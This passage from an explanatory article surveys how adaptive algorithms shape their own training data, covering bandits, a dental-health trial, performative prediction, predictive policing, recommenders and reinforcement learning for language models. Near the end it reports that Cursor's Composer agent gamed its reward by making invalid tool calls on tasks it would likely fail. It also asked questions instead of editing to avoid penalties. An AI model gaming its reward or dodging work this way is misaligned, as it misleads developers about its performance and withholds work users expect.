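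Both remedies require extra pulls of inferior arms. With the wider spread, an arm that is worse by Δ gets about 2γ · ln(T/γ)/Δ² pulls when rewards have a standard deviation of 1. For Δ = 1, γ = 10 and 10,000 decisions, that is 138 pulls, against 18 with ordinary Thompson sampling. In simulations, Yan and Zhong found that setting γ or β to (1 + ln ln T)², about 10 for 10,000 decisions, brought the coverage of 95 per cent intervals close to its target. Higher values added regret and hardly improved the intervals.

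These guarantees cover long runs without context, in which each arm's mean reward stays fixed and the algorithm updates after every decision. A health app that updates once a week and whose users lose interest meets none of these conditions. In the two-step example, setting γ = 10 would reduce the standard deviation of p between trials from 0.29 to 0.12, but the average reward would still vary by about 0.015, several times the standard error a team with 100,000 participants would report.

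### The Oralytics trials

The designers of Oralytics combined Thompson sampling with a smooth curve like the one in softmax. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023. The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. The algorithm based each decision on the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before.

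Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a prompt with the probability that prompting helps. This counts every possible positive effect, however small, as 1 and every other effect as 0. Oralytics replaced this jump from 0 to 1 with a logistic curve, so effects near zero count as a value in between. Zhang and colleagues state that the modified algorithm meets their definition of replicability. Their theorems assume that everyone joins at the same time, but Oralytics recruited about five people every two weeks. The researchers expect the main ideas to carry over but have not proved it.

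Every Sunday, the algorithm updated a single model with the data of all participants. Trella and colleagues later simulated the trial with and without this pooling, using models fitted to the real participants. Pooling raised the average brushing score from 69.4 to 69.7 seconds, a small gain given that it also lets one person's chance results affect everyone's prompts.

To repeat the trial, other teams also need to know exactly what the algorithm did, so the designers decided in advance how the system should respond to faults. Each morning, it prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. When the service went down in November 2023 and again in January 2024, affecting 23 and 24 participants, their phones could follow the last schedule they had received. If the system failed to build a schedule, it chose each prompt with a probability of 0.5.

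Trella and colleagues then tested whether what the algorithm appeared to learn was real or due to chance. They simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no advantage in a given situation, and compared what the algorithm appeared to learn there with what it had learned in the real trial. The evidence that evening prompts help people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app was stronger than chance would explain. The algorithm had also appeared to learn that morning prompts help people who had brushed poorly and not opened the app but had received more prompts. The simulations without any advantage produced very similar patterns, so this second finding was probably a chance result that another trial would not repeat.

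The trial's registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists the main question as whether sending a prompt improves brushing compared with not sending one. Trella and colleagues left that analysis to later work, and it does not seem to have appeared yet.

A later study of the same data, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that many prompts came too late. The system timed them using the brushing habits that participants had reported before the trial, and it never updated these times. The study divided each day into a morning and an evening window. In 47.6 per cent of the 1,808 windows in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed, the brushing came first, so the prompt could no longer affect it. A weak average effect in this trial could therefore reflect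 late prompts rather than ineffective messages.

Gullapalli and colleagues developed a method that learns each person's brushing times, and they are now using it in a second trial. The registry record reproduced in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants, a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027. One group gets standard instruction and feedback for 19 weeks, and the other also gets personalized coaching from a reinforcement learning algorithm, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*. The trial can show whether the revised app improves on standard care, but it cannot show whether the first trial's findings would repeat, because the team has changed both the algorithm and the timing of the prompts.

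## When the world responds to the system's actions

The biased averages and lock-in described so far can arise from selective observation alone, even if the world stays the same. But an algorithm's actions can also change people or markets. Readers of a news site who see politics every day may grow more interested in it, and sports fans may stop visiting. These responses change the click rates themselves, so the algorithm has to estimate quantities that its own choices keep changing.

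A log alone often cannot show whether a system's own actions caused a change in its data. If clicks on a site's sports articles fall by four fifths, the site may have shown fewer of them. If clicks per showing fall as well, readers may have lost interest, the sports fans may have left, or the football season may have ended. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish internal changes, which result from using the model, from external ones, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. To tell them apart, the site needs a comparison group that has received randomly chosen articles from the start, because the end of the season affects those readers too but the algorithm's choices do not.

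Exploration helps against selective observation because it fills gaps in the data, but it cannot restore a taste that readers have lost or bring back readers who have left.

### Five loops in lending

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision affects. They checked the classification against 27 papers, many of them about fairness. Lending can contain all five loops at once:

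| Loop | What the lender's decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | After many refusals in one district, its residents stop applying |
| Individual | The applicant's real ability to repay | A loan pays for a van, and the borrower earns more |
| Feature | The recorded input | The borrower repays, and the credit score rises |
| Model | Which cases become training data | The lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
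| Outcome | The result of the loan | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default |

Only the model loop is pure selective observation. In the others, something about the applicants, their records or their loans changes.

The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse, because a credit score is supposed to measure the ability to repay. An applicant who opens extra credit lines to look more reliable raises the score without becoming more able to repay. In the outcome loop, a borrower who could have repaid at a lower interest rate defaults at a higher one. The default enters the training data, and the next model rates similar applicants as riskier.

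The type of loop also affects whether an existing error grows or shrinks. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends an item to 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users left if they got no recommendation, and newcomers tended to join the larger group. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature loop, the system at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the users' clicks gradually corrected the record until the error disappeared. These simulations rely on assumptions about how people respond, so they show what each loop can do but not how common it is.

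### Retraining in a world that reacts

The bank whose high interest rate causes the default it predicted is also the opening example of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to forecast. Write θ for the parameters of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of the data after someone puts that model into use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. If it is not, each retraining fits the model to data that the previous model helped to produce:

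θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θₜ)

Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of a product, in hundreds, and gives the product more shelf space when the forecast is high. Average sales are 1 + e·θ, where θ is the forecast and e is the strength of the feedback. If the shop retrains to minimise squared error, and has enough data to measure the average precisely, the new forecast is the average under the old one:

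θₜ₊₁ = 1 + e·θₜ

| e | Successive forecasts, starting from 0 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Approach 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rise without limit |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | Approach 2/3 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternate forever |

With e = 0.5, a forecast of 2 leads to average sales of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the shop has no reason to change it. Each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 2. In general, retraining multiplies the distance from 1/(1 − e) by e, so the forecasts settle only if e is between −1 and 1. In a real shop with e above 1, sales would eventually reach a limit, such as the number of customers, and the formula would no longer apply.

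A positive e makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling, and a negative e makes it partly self-negating. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. A model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Another model predicts that a patient will soon have to return to hospital, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. In the records, the first model looks accurate and the second looks wrong, although the second may have done what the hospital wanted.

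### When retraining settles

For more general models, Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of the response by a number ε such that

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. A small ε means that similar models lead to similar data. The result also uses two properties of the loss function. Its curvature in θ must be at least γ, so that it has a clear minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Retraining is then certain to converge to a single model if

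ε < γ / β

Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the shop's squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is again that e lies between −1 and 1. In other problems, retraining may still converge when ε is above the limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Retraining can fail to converge when people's behavior changes abruptly at some threshold in the prediction. Suppose a traffic service predicts the probability of a jam on a road. If the prediction is 1/2 or more, all drivers avoid the road and there is no jam. If it is lower, they all take the road and cause one. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0. This example has the same mathematical form as one by Perdomo and colleagues, in which no model is stable because every prediction leads to an outcome that contradicts it.

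The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of which models came before it. This assumption fails when people keep habits or opinions they formed under an earlier model.

### A stable model need not be the best one

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. In this theory, the best model is the one with the lowest error on the data it produces. A stable model is often not the best one, though the two coincide in the shop example if the forecast affects only average sales and not their spread.

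Suppose a site predicts with probability f that a certain reader will open a newsletter, and promotes it more when f is high. The true probability is

p = 0.7 + 0.25 · (f − 0.5)

These numbers fit a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues. The stable prediction is about 0.767, where the prediction equals p. The expected squared error of a prediction f is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first term comes from the randomness of a yes-or-no outcome, and the second from predicting the wrong probability. At the stable prediction, the error is 0.179. If the site predicts 0.9 instead, p rises to 0.8 and the error falls to 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. The error falls because the higher prediction makes the reader more predictable, which outweighs being wrong by ten percentage points. Retraining does not find this solution because it treats the current data as given and only corrects the probability.

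Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and the best one can differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. With weak feedback, retraining therefore ends close to the best model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that with stronger feedback, retraining can converge to the worst one. Suppose the reader's true probability is p = 0.5 + 0.75 · (f − 0.5) when the site predicts f. A prediction of 0.9 has an error of 0.17. Retraining moves the prediction to 0.8, then 0.725, and on towards 0.5, where the error reaches its maximum of 0.25. The site would get the lowest error by predicting 0 or 1 and letting its promotion push the reader most of the way there. That model may be bad for the reader, even though it has the lowest error.

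### Learners that choose their own data

Performative prediction describes a changing population. *Reciprocal Learning* (Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer, 2024) studies the case where the population is fixed and the model influences only which data enter its training sample. Examples include bandit algorithms and self-training, in which a model labels new data and then learns from its own labels.

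They ask when both the model and the sample stop changing. Suppose a change of size 1 in the current model and sample changes the next sample by at most L. The process converges if

L ≤ 1 / (1 + β/γ)

For squared error, this means L can be at most 1/2. The proofs that the next sample changes gradually require the model to predict probabilities rather than definite labels, and the selection of new data to be either random or smoothed by an extra term. Without such a limit on the sample's changes, the process can diverge.

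A learner that only adds data cannot converge in this sense, because its sample keeps growing. The convergence results cover learners that also remove old data, such as a bandit algorithm that learns only from its last 10,000 decisions. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that such versions of Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy converge, while upper-confidence-bound methods like UCB1 have no such guarantee. The conclusion about epsilon-greedy is doubtful, because the proof relies on probabilities that change gradually with the model, and epsilon-greedy's probabilities jump whenever the arm with the highest estimated reward changes. The result seems to require a smoothed version of the algorithm.

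The conclusion is also compatible with the finding that UCB1 divides its pulls between tied arms in nearly the same way in every long run, while Thompson sampling does not. Rodemann and colleagues average over the algorithm's random draws when they describe how the sample changes, and that average can settle even if individual runs end up with very different samples.

### Predictive policing

Some police departments have used software to predict where crime will occur and sent patrols there. Officers find crimes mainly where they patrol, and those crimes become data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop with a variant of the Pólya urn. In the model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, choosing each with probability equal to its share of recorded crime, and adds any crime found there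 to the record. The true crime rates never change, so the model captures how patrols affect which crimes are recorded, but not how crime itself responds to patrols.

If visits to two districts are equally likely to find a crime, each district's final share of patrols depends on the starting records and on chance. If a visit finds a crime with probability 10 per cent in one district and 11 per cent in the other, the second district's share of patrols approaches 100 per cent. Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. An algorithm meant to find as many crimes as possible should always choose the second district, and would incur no further regret once it did. Ensign and colleagues instead want patrols to match each district's share of crime, which would give the second district about 52 per cent of patrols.

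A simulation of districts in Oakland, California, used police records and estimates of drug use from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen district had 7. The estimated true rates were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first district should have received 61 per cent of patrols. In the urn model, its share approached 100 per cent. In 300 simulated years with PredPol, a commercial program, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct value.

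Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the record no matter where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula in the paper gives the first district about 66 per cent of patrols, which is still too high but well short of all of them. The calculation assumes that residents in every district report crime at the true rate, which Ensign and colleagues consider unrealistic.

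They also propose a correction that leaves the prediction software unchanged. If a district gets 90 per cent of the patrols, the police discard 90 per cent of the records of crimes they discover there before the program learns from the rest. In the other district, they discard 10 per cent. The remaining records reflect crime rates rather than patrol levels, and in the simulations the predictions moved close to the correct values. But with this split and equal crime rates, the police would discard 82 per cent of their records. Weighting the records, explained in "Estimating effects from data the algorithm chose", avoids this waste.

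There is much less evidence from actual use. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation that found PredPol's predictions disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. This finding does not establish that a feedback loop made the bias worse, because a program trained once on biased records could produce the same pattern without feedback.

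In a real city, patrols may also deter crime. The number of crimes to discover would then fall in the most heavily patrolled districts, which would work against the runaway in the urn model. A city could therefore have both a selective-observation loop that concentrates patrols and a deterrent effect that spreads them out again, but the simulations include only the loop.

### Recommender systems

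Recommender systems choose what to show people and learn from what they watch, buy or read. Most research on their long-run effects uses simulations, and the results depend on the details of those simulations. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) calls the evidence "sparse and often contradictory". In its simulations, most recommender systems concentrated purchases on fewer items, but only some made users more alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) argues that researchers should track such effects over many rounds of retraining, because a single snapshot can be misleading.

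*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large field experiment that followed users over time on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For one week in 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking score of these videos for a randomly chosen 10 per cent of users, in each case until the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. At least one of the videos reached 18.5 per cent of the treatment group and 2.3 per cent of the control group.

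The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent that week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender system. It had rarely shown celebrity content to some users who would have liked it, so it had little data that could reveal the mistake. The campaign acted as forced exploration. These users watched the videos, and the system learned from this and recommended more celebrity content.

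In this account, the system learned about tastes that users already had. The first step is therefore selective observation, and the longer viewing times are a response to the better-matched feed. Random assignment gives strong evidence that the campaign caused the increase in viewing time. The evidence for this explanation is less direct, because some users may have formed a habit of watching at night or looked for more celebrity videos themselves. To separate these causes, the platform could have stopped the system from learning from the campaign data for a random half of the treated users.

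An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives clearer evidence of lasting changes in people's behaviour. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 users. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. These users also followed more conservative activists.

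Among users who had started with the algorithmic feed, switching it off did not reverse these effects. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts they discovered through the algorithm, and so keep seeing their posts. If so, what a chronological feed shows depends on what the algorithm did earlier. The theory of performative prediction leaves out this kind of dependence on the past. But the users had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure.

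Other results count against strong political feedback. In the X experiment, neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a significant effect on party allegiance or on hostility between supporters of different parties. Gauthier and colleagues also review a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence that their algorithms confine people to one-sided content. The asymmetry on X means that a null result from switching an algorithm off does not rule out earlier effects, but it does not explain why switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on party allegiance or hostility. Seven weeks may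 be too short for such attitudes to change, but these experiments provide no evidence that they would change later.

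## What reinforcement learning adds: actions that choose the next situation

The people and markets in the previous section responded to a policy over days, months or years. In reinforcement learning, each action also affects the next state, the situation in which the algorithm chooses next. A bandit algorithm still encounters every kind of visitor if it never shows sports articles, whereas a reinforcement learner that never makes a certain move never reaches the situations that follow from it, so it gets no data on the choices available there.

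### The states a policy visits

The state-visitation distribution describes how often a policy reaches each state. *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient*, a 2021 paper, defines it for a policy π that starts in state s₀ as

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γʰ · P(sₕ = s | s₀, π), summed over h = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₕ is the state after h steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1.

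A simple game has five positions and two possible moves at each. The correct move leads to the next position or, at the fifth, earns a reward of 10. A wrong move ends the episode (one play of the game) with a reward of 1. A policy that makes the correct move with probability p each time reaches the fifth position in p⁴ of its episodes, which is 6 per cent for p = 0.5 and 66 per cent for p = 0.9. The rules of the game never change, but every update that changes p also changes how often each position appears in the data for the next update.

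### How one lucky episode separates the runs

A policy that moves at random wins the large reward with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 per episode. The chance of at least one win in 20 episodes is

1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47

By then, about 47 per cent of runs have therefore received the large reward at least once, while the data from the other 53 per cent contain no episode with a reward above 1.

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, turns this difference in data into a difference in behavior. For each state s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking a and then acting as well as possible. After a step that gives reward r and leads to state s′, it makes the update

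Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), combines a reward that the algorithm has observed with its own estimate of what comes next. Researchers call this use of its own estimates bootstrapping.

Suppose γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and the algorithm repeats its updates on the recorded steps until the estimates settle. In a run with a win, the estimated value of the correct move is 10 at the fifth position, 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the fourth, and 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56 at the third, second and first. All of these exceed the reward of 1 for a wrong move. In a run without a win, no position has an estimated value above 1, so the estimate for the correct first move is at most 0.9. The algorithm therefore rates a wrong first move, which ends the game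 at once, above the correct one.

Now both runs switch to epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, which gives the less attractive of two moves a probability of 0.05. Once the run without a win has tried the wrong move at every position, it can win only by making five exploratory moves in a row:

| | Run with an early win | Run without one |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the correct first move | 6.56 | at most 0.9 |
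| Episodes that reach the fifth position | 81% | 1 in 160,000 |
| Episodes that win the large reward | 77% | 1 in 3.2 million |

In a two-armed bandit problem, the same ε would soon correct a bad start. It hardly helps in this game, because a single exploratory move leads only to the next position, where the greedy choice is again to stop. A longer random phase would help. After 100 random episodes, 96 per cent of runs would have at least one win. But each additional move in the sequence halves the chance that a random episode ends in a win. If the sequence had ten moves, only 2 per cent of runs would have a win after 20 random episodes.

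Experiments with rare rewards also show large differences between runs. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) repeated one training set-up with different random seeds, and the success rate in later tests ranged from about 26 to 67 per cent. Success rates during training were a poor guide to these differences. Two runs with training success rates of 36 and 35 per cent had test success rates of 64 and 39 per cent.

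### Errors that spread through a neural network

The game above needs only ten estimates, but a video game has far too many possible screens for a table. A deep Q-network, or DQN, instead computes the estimates with a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

( Q_θ(s, a) − [ r + γ · max Q_θ⁻(s′, a′) ] )²

where θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, which keeps the target from moving at every update.

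A neural network generalizes, so an update on one state also changes the estimates for others. Suppose this wrongly raises the value of the fourth position to 5 in the run without a win. Bootstrapping then raises the values of the correct moves at the third, second and first positions to 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65. The agent now heads for the fourth position, where it collects data that can correct the error and may find the large reward. If an update elsewhere instead lowers the value of the fourth position below 1 in the successful run, the agent may start ending the game at once, which leaves it with almost no new data on that position. This is another case of the hot stove effect, except that the network can develop the bias without any bad experience at that position.

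Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, trained two kinds of agent on 15 Atari video games and measured how much one update changes a policy. In a typical run of DQN, a single update used only 32 recorded steps but changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of all states. Over ten million updates, that comes to a million changes per state. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10 per cent change in the policy would take, the median answer was 1,000.

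Most of these changes seem to serve no purpose. In the game Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update after the score had stopped improving. Noisy updates of a deep network are the likely cause, because the churn dropped sharply when Schaul and colleagues trained only a linear model. The changing data were not the main cause, because the churn continued when they fixed the data distribution.

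Churn still affects the data that an agent collects, because it makes the agent try different actions. In many games, agents learned well with ε = 0, but performance often collapsed when Schaul and colleagues also removed most of the churn from the agents' behavior. To do this, they had each agent act on a copy of its network and refreshed the copy only every 120,000 frames.

Later work found that reducing churn can improve learning. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, describe a cycle in which changes in the value estimates alter the policy, and the altered policy biases later value estimates. They penalized changes in the network's outputs for states outside the current training batch. With networks four times the usual width, this raised the average score on a simulated four-legged robot from 3,014 to 4,917. This result is compatible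 with the findings of Schaul and colleagues, who also found that exploration needs far less churn than DQN produces.

### Replay buffers and off-policy data

Data are on-policy if they come from the policy that the algorithm is currently improving, and off-policy if they come from another policy, such as an older version. Q-learning can use off-policy data because it computes its target from the next action with the highest estimated value under current estimates, regardless of what the older policy did next.

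*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, warned that on-policy learning can create harmful feedback because the current weights determine the next training data. The weights may then get stuck at a poor solution or diverge. DQN therefore stores its most recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. These samples come from many earlier policies, so a sudden change in the current policy affects the training data only gradually.

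The buffer also lets the algorithm reuse rare events, a benefit that *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) emphasizes. After 20 random episodes, a run with one win has recorded about 40 steps, and only one of them earned 10. A random batch of 32 contains that step more than half the time. Repeated updates can then carry its value back to the first position, as in the example above. If the algorithm used each step once and discarded it, the win would raise only the estimate at the fifth position, and the run would have to revisit the earlier positions to pass the value back.

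However, a replay buffer cannot supply steps that the run never took. In the run without a win, the algorithm can replay its 37 or so steps indefinitely without learning that the large reward exists. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) also explains that a small buffer loses useful data too soon, while a large one keeps data that no longer apply.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists off-policy learning as one element of the "deadly triad", along with bootstrapping and function approximation (using a model such as a neural network in place of a table). Together, the three can make value estimates grow without limit.

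### When one learner trains on another's data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested whether a second learner could do as well as a successful one by training on its data. They used pairs of DQN-type agents. Both agents in a pair trained on the same batches in the same order, but only the active agent's actions produced the data. The passive agent had the same design but different random starting weights.

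The passive agents generally did much worse. After 100 million steps of training, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states, on average across 57 Atari games. They tended to agree on the value of the actions that the active agent usually took, but less on the others. A passive agent that overestimates a rarely tried action will choose it in tests, but never learns from the mistake because its own choices produce no training data.

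Ostrovski and colleagues then found that bootstrapping did not fully explain the failure. When they gave the passive agent the same targets as the active one, it stopped overestimating but still failed in all but the easiest games. In another test, they froze a well-trained agent and trained a copy of it on data that the frozen agent kept producing. The copy started with a good policy but deteriorated quickly in most games. The gap shrank when the data included more random actions, or when the passive agent trained partly on its own experience. A 10 to 20 per cent share of its own data helped substantially, and an equal mixture removed the gap.

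*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 31 tasks with a more recent kind of agent, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. Passive agents again did worse in most tasks, because their policies led them into states that the active agent had rarely visited. Training only on recordings of expert play made the problem worse, since these rarely show what happens after a mistake. Adding about 10 per cent of the agent's own data restored performance. About 6 per cent was enough on average when the agent collected data only after its model began making unusually large errors.

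Both studies show that feedback between actions and data can correct errors as well as amplify them. When an agent acts on a wrong estimate, the resulting data usually reveals the error. Training on a fixed dataset removes this correction.

### How much complete runs differ

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated robot tasks. Runs of the same algorithm on the same task differed only in their random seed. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30 per cent of PPO's runs failed. On another, PPO's scores ranged from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000.

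Their measure of variation is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. On 21 tasks that all four tested algorithms could learn to some extent, the average gaps were:

| Algorithm | Gap over the whole run | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC2 | 18% | 17% |
| TD-MPC | 12% | 11% |

In comparison, the gap was at most 5 per cent in their supervised learning experiments. This fits the idea that learners diverge more when they collect their own data, but the tasks and training methods also differed, and those differences could also explain the result.

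More training did not necessarily make the runs more alike, as PPO and SAC varied more at the end than over the whole run. On five Atari games, Rainbow's median score was more than twice that of its predecessor, DQN, but its gap was only slightly smaller, at 14 per cent compared with 17 per cent.

### Language models that learn from their own answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The state is the problem plus the text so far. Each token the model adds becomes part of the next state, so an early choice of method determines which later steps the model is trained on.

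*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop. Training raises the probability of answers that worked, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new solutions and narrows further. Developers monitor this with entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible answers:

H = − Σ π(y | x) · log π(y | x), summed over all answers y to problem x

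With the natural logarithm, four equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.39. If one answer has a probability of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, the entropy falls to 0.17.

A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If all the answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. Suppose the model solves a hard problem with probability 1/32 per attempt. A group of eight attempts then contains at least one correct answer 22 per cent of the time. If training on easier problems reduces the chance per attempt to 1/320, that figure drops to 2.5 per cent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes how models concentrate probability on answers to problems they have already solved.

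The narrowing may not show in the usual accuracy score, which counts single attempts. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO three times and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The runs solved 7.6 to 8.7 per cent of problems on a single attempt, and 43.3 to 47.8 per cent at least once in 256 attempts. The run with the lowest single-attempt score had the highest 256-attempt score. With only three runs, this order may be due to chance, but it shows that the two scores can rank runs differently.

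Other recent experiments found small differences in accuracy between runs. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to locate items on a computer screen, three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint ended within 0.9 percentage points of each other. For models that write code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations between runs of at most 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and up to about 1 point for those with 7 billion. These models begin with useful skills from earlier training, so their runs depend less on a lucky first success than the runs in the five-move game.

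Runs with similar accuracy can differ in other ways. In *QLPO* (2026), the accuracy of three GRPO runs varied by 0.5 points around 68.7 per cent, but the average length of their answers varied by more than a tenth. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured an effect on behavior in three runs with the same reward for accuracy and got +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher who had trained only one model could have reported the effect with the wrong sign. When several behaviors earn the same reward, chance can determine which one a model learns, as it can with tied arms in a bandit problem.

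However, collapse is not always due to chance. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary GRPO consistently failed on one of the tested models, even after the researchers filtered the data and tuned the settings. Developers can counteract narrowing by penalizing departures from the original model or by giving a bonus for rarely seen answers, much as UCB1 does for rarely pulled arms. According to the survey, a simple entropy bonus of fixed strength is not enough.

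### Retraining on live users

The company Cursor uses this kind of learning in Tab, a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. The programmer can accept or ignore each suggestion. An accepted edit changes the code, so it becomes part of the model's next input. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company retrains the model on programmers' responses. At the time, Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

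In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. But a model that becomes too cautious produces little data that could reveal the mistake.

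Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely in proportion to their reward. The basic form of this method needs on-policy data, so the company has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. A programmer could therefore get a suggestion in the morning but none for identical code in the afternoon if other programmers had rejected similar suggestions in between.

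The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of rejected ones fell.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor was retraining its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way, with a new version as often as every five hours. Composer makes tool calls to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the filter removed those failures from the data and they no longer counted against it. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

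Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward. Each new version must also pass fixed tests before release, which gives the company a check that doesn't depend on data from the current policy. To measure how much a single user's response contributed to such a change in behavior, engineers would have to let the altered model act again, as explained in "Reconstructing a past decision and finding why it changed".

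## Estimating effects from data the algorithm chose

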